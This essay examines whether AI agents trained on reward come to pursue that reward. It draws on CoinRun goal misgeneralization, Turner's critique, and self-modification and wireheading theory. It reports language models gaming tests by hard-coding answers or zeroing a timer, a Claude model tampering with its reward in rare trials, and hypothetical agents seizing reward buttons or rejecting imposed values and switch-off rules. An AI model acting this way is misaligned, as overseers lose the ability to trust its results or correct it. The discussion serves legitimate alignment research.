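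The agent discovers the subgoals, but the main reward determines which ones are worth having. A restaurant manager told to make a profit might decide unprompted to learn butchery, but the goal of making a profit would still have come from someone else. The Decoder notes that OaK also relies on the reward hypothesis, and Sutton told Patel that the right thing to do is "the thing that gets you reward".

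The baby in the video fits this account less well, because a rattle that never affected the baby's forecast of reward would not produce a subtask under the rule above. Sutton and colleagues allow for other kinds of subtask, and Sutton would also reward an agent for coming to understand its surroundings, which would give it a reason to play. OaK is still mostly a plan. The Tech reports that Sutton has no large-scale example, mainly because networks can't yet keep learning reliably without forgetting what they knew or losing the ability to learn more.

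### What a reward does to a network

Sutton's plan assumes that an agent trained on a reward will pursue that reward. Alex Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, the simplest of which changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, G is the return that followed the action, and α sets the step size. The return only multiplies the change, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or to have it as a goal.

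Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As it does so, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and move the arm towards it. Turner asks why the robot should come to care about the button any more than about the blue walls of the room where it was trained, which were also there every time.

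Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies the reward. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, but few people make that their main aim.

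Some algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that a person learning this way would have to travel across the world to try cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Training an agent on reward doesn't by definition make reward its goal, but reward can become one, and the essay doesn't rule this out. It makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a perfect planner that maximises reward, and it says little about agents that plan with a learned model. Turner also concedes that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

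### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration that a learned goal can differ from the reward comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

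Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, unlike in specification gaming, but "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so the agent could not learn from the reward which goal to pursue.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) measured this with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, while a program that switched at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters could easily explain the small difference.

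When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also ran experiments that separated the reward from other things that had accompanied it. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned more about the colour than the shape. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though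 the extra keys were useless.

These agents were small networks, and describing them as having goals takes some interpretation. The agent's goal might have been to run right or to reach a tall wall, although further tests favoured running right. Still, the results show that specifying a reward correctly does not guarantee that the agent will adopt it as a goal.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug. If the drug would give a reward of 10 but the person forecasts −5, they never take it, and so never correct the forecast. The forecast began as an approximation of the reward, but in this situation it determines what the person does.

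### Do language models pursue reward?

Language models trained with verifiable rewards have made this question more practical. By 2025, some had learned to pass a programming task's tests without solving the task. A model asked to write a sorting function, for example, might write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

This is specification gaming, but it doesn't show that the model's goal is reward. Its goal might be to make the tests pass, or training might have strengthened a habit of writing such code. A model whose goal was the reward itself would alter the stored score if it could, whether or not the tests passed. In 2024, Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model to do this in stages, starting with milder forms of cheating. The model modified its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

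Some cases are harder to classify. One model, told to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. This counts as tampering with the reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but not if it is an instrument that the function reads, like the step counter on the paint shaker.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several motives that could produce high scores in training. One model might care about the return that reinforces its current action. Another might want developers to select it for deployment so that it can have influence, and would give up reward if that helped. The paper treats habits such as hard-coding answers to faulty tests separately, because a model with such a habit need not care about reward or selection. All of these models could behave alike in training, and would act differently only when reward, selection and habit favoured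 different actions.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. A model that writes that it should do something "to get higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating text about AI systems from its training data. But exposure to that text weakens part of Turner's original argument. The rubbish-collecting robot had no concept of reward when training began, whereas a language model already has one when reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start, and Turner has since said that he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022.

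Pretraining may also influence a model's goals more than the reward does. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes illustrates this with guesses about a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, human feedback to 1% and rewards for verified answers to 30%. On these numbers, nearly all of the improvement comes from pretraining on human writing. Byrnes expects this to change as developers select more strongly for success, and cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

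So a person can specify a reward without the agent inheriting it as a goal. This is a gap in the inheritance argument if we use that argument to predict what an agent will pursue. But it doesn't follow that the agent chose its goal. The CoinRun agent never compared running right with collecting coins. Its goal resulted from what was easy for its network to learn and from where the designers put the coins. The designers influenced the goal without intending to, and moving the coins in 2% of levels could change it.

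### Would an agent protect its final goal?

An agent that rewrote its final goal would come closer to choosing its own goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a rational agent would normally refuse to do this, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. The corridor agent declined to switch rewards for the same reason.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) rejects this conclusion. He notes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work out how to reach a fixed goal, while philosophers usually mean something stronger, the ability to decide one's own goal. He argues that a general AI, one that understands the world broadly and not just a single domain, could be autonomous in the stronger sense.

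People sometimes abandon a political cause for their family, or the reverse. Those who think an agent's final goal stays fixed reply that evolution left humans with a jumble of competing drives, so such people never had a single final goal to change. Totschnig accepts that this explains some cases. His main objections are that both the meaning and the validity of an agent's goal depend on how the agent understands the world.

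An agent can reinterpret its goal without changing the wording. Suppose an AI told to make paper clips could turn all the paper in the world, and everyone who might use the clips, into bent pieces of wire. If it decided that wire nobody could ever use didn't count as paper clips, it would have a reason to stop well before that point. More precise wording doesn't settle what a goal means, because technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. A scientist with an old commission to measure the aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light, would have to decide whether to give up or work out what the patron would have wanted.

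This argument is strong because the agent never has to reject its own goal. The goal stays the same in name while the agent's behaviour changes, possibly in ways its designers could not have predicted. The argument is less convincing as evidence that the agent is giving itself a goal, because some way of resolving the ambiguity must already exist, and designers can influence it, for example by training the agent to ask.

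Totschnig's argument about validity is more ambitious. He claims that a general AI would understand that a goal has force only because of some value behind it, and would adopt only goals it considered valid. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but he expects a general AI to revise its original goal whichever view is right.

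The argument is weakest where it moves from understanding to motivation. An AI could write an essay explaining why a universe full of paper clips would be worthless and still keep making paper clips, just as an agent can understand what people want without caring whether they get it. If writing the essay did change its behaviour, the AI must already have had some disposition to act on its conclusions about value. The regress of criteria would then end in that disposition. If there are objective values, the content of the new goal might come from neither the agent nor its designers, which would be an exception to the inheritance argument. But something would still have to make the agent respond to those values.

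Each side accuses the other of modelling AI on the wrong thing. Bostrom warns against attributing human scruples to machines. Totschnig replies that the paper-clip AI is modelled on today's narrow systems, such as a self-driving car that can't learn anything about life beyond the road. The Ethics Blog (2022) suggests that Totschnig may himself be projecting human self-images onto AI, since a machine that examines its deepest commitments closely resembles a philosopher.

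Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, thinks an agent could change its goal because its knowledge or planning time is limited. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so it might not foresee that an action will change its goal. It might also lack the time to search for the best plan. Suppose an agent accepts the first plan that should produce at least 1,000 paper clips. If that plan produces 1,200 and also changes its goal, the agent will take it, even though a longer search would have found a plan that produced 5,000 and left the goal unchanged.

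### When a rational agent rewrites itself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2016) showed that even a perfect reasoner might rewrite its goal, depending on how it evaluates the future. While acting, the agents in the paper can replace their own utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome or history.

Suppose an agent has ten steps left. At each step it can try to make a paper clip, with a 50% chance of success, and its utility is the number of clips. It can also, without using up a step, install a new utility function that gives 1 for every step whatever happens. It would then have no reason to make clips, so assume it makes none. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would compare the options as follows.

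| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming that its behaviour won't change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present function, allowing for changed behaviour | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may rewrite itself by accident. Only the realistic agent, which foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goal, has a reason to keep that goal. Omohundro and Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds for realistic agents, but it doesn't follow from rationality alone. Even a realistic agent would accept a new utility function if that led to more clips. This might happen if, for example, another agent will trade only with agents that have given up an old hostility.

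None of these agents finds a new goal by reflection. The hedonistic agent changes its function because the new one gives higher numbers, which somebody built it to seek. Dennis describes a more attractive arrangement, in which an agent has a higher-level goal of serving humanity, makes paper clips only until there are enough, and then picks another product. This agent drops goals freely, but always judges them by the higher-level goal. Dennis doubts that keeping that goal fixed disqualifies the agent from being fully autonomous, and most people who watched it work would probably call it autonomous too.

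### Wireheading

The hedonistic agent's choice is an example of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its reward signal and sets it high instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. The name alludes to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Wireheading is an obvious risk of letting an agent set its own reward. The corridor agent, for example, could give itself a reward of a million for staying put.

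In Turner's example, the robot might learn this by accident. Suppose binning a piece of rubbish earns a reward of 1, and the robot bumps into a button that earns a reward of 10. By the formula for Δθ, that one press changes the network ten times as much as binning a piece of rubbish does, and the robot becomes more likely to press the button again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

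Once the robot can predict this, Turner expects it to leave the button alone. A robot that already cares about clearing rubbish can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. But the essay also quotes Turner's colleague Quintin Pope, who suggests that such a robot might seize the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the robot's values.

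People also, in effect, edit their own reward functions to agree with what they have decided they want. Byrnes gives the examples of an alcoholic who takes disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person with an opioid addiction who takes naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. This is nearly the opposite of wireheading, and from the patient's point of view it is admirable. Byrnes asks the reader to consider it from the point of view of a programmer who wrote the reward function. If an agent can edit that function to suit its learned goals, the programmer can no longer predict its behaviour from the code or correct it by changing the reward.

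### Whether anyone should want this

Totschnig presents his conclusion as both good and bad news. If a general AI can reject a senseless goal, we need not fear one that turns the world into paper clips. But we also can't expect to keep one as a loyal servant by giving it the right goal. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes the corresponding fear that a superintelligence could generate goals so different from ours that they threaten our survival.

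Whether this is good news depends on what the AI would adopt in place of the paper clips. The random reward in the corridor wasn't based on anyone's wishes, but that didn't make it a good one. Abandoning paper clips would be a great improvement if the AI came to value human lives, but not if it switched to staples. Totschnig argues that the AI's goals would follow its own understanding of value, and he accepts that we can't foresee what that understanding would be.

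Dennis is more interested in flexibility than in independence, and thinks one of AI's main limitations is that we can't program agents to adopt and drop goals sensibly. For example, a care-home robot meant to keep residents to a timetable should set it aside when someone is dying. OaK would also provide some flexibility, because its agents could invent and discard subproblems while the main reward stayed the same.

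A robot that can set aside the timetable on its own judgement might also set aside the rule that staff can switch it off. Dennis suggests that people could impose values that the agent can't change and leave its other goals open, provided they can state those values accurately. She argues that this could still count as full autonomy, since on some of the accounts Totschnig discusses, an AI's values also become fixed once it has acquired them. But the arrangement might not last. If Totschnig is right about validity, a sufficiently general AI would eventually ask why it should accept the imposed values, and it might not be satisfied with the answer that someone had installed them.
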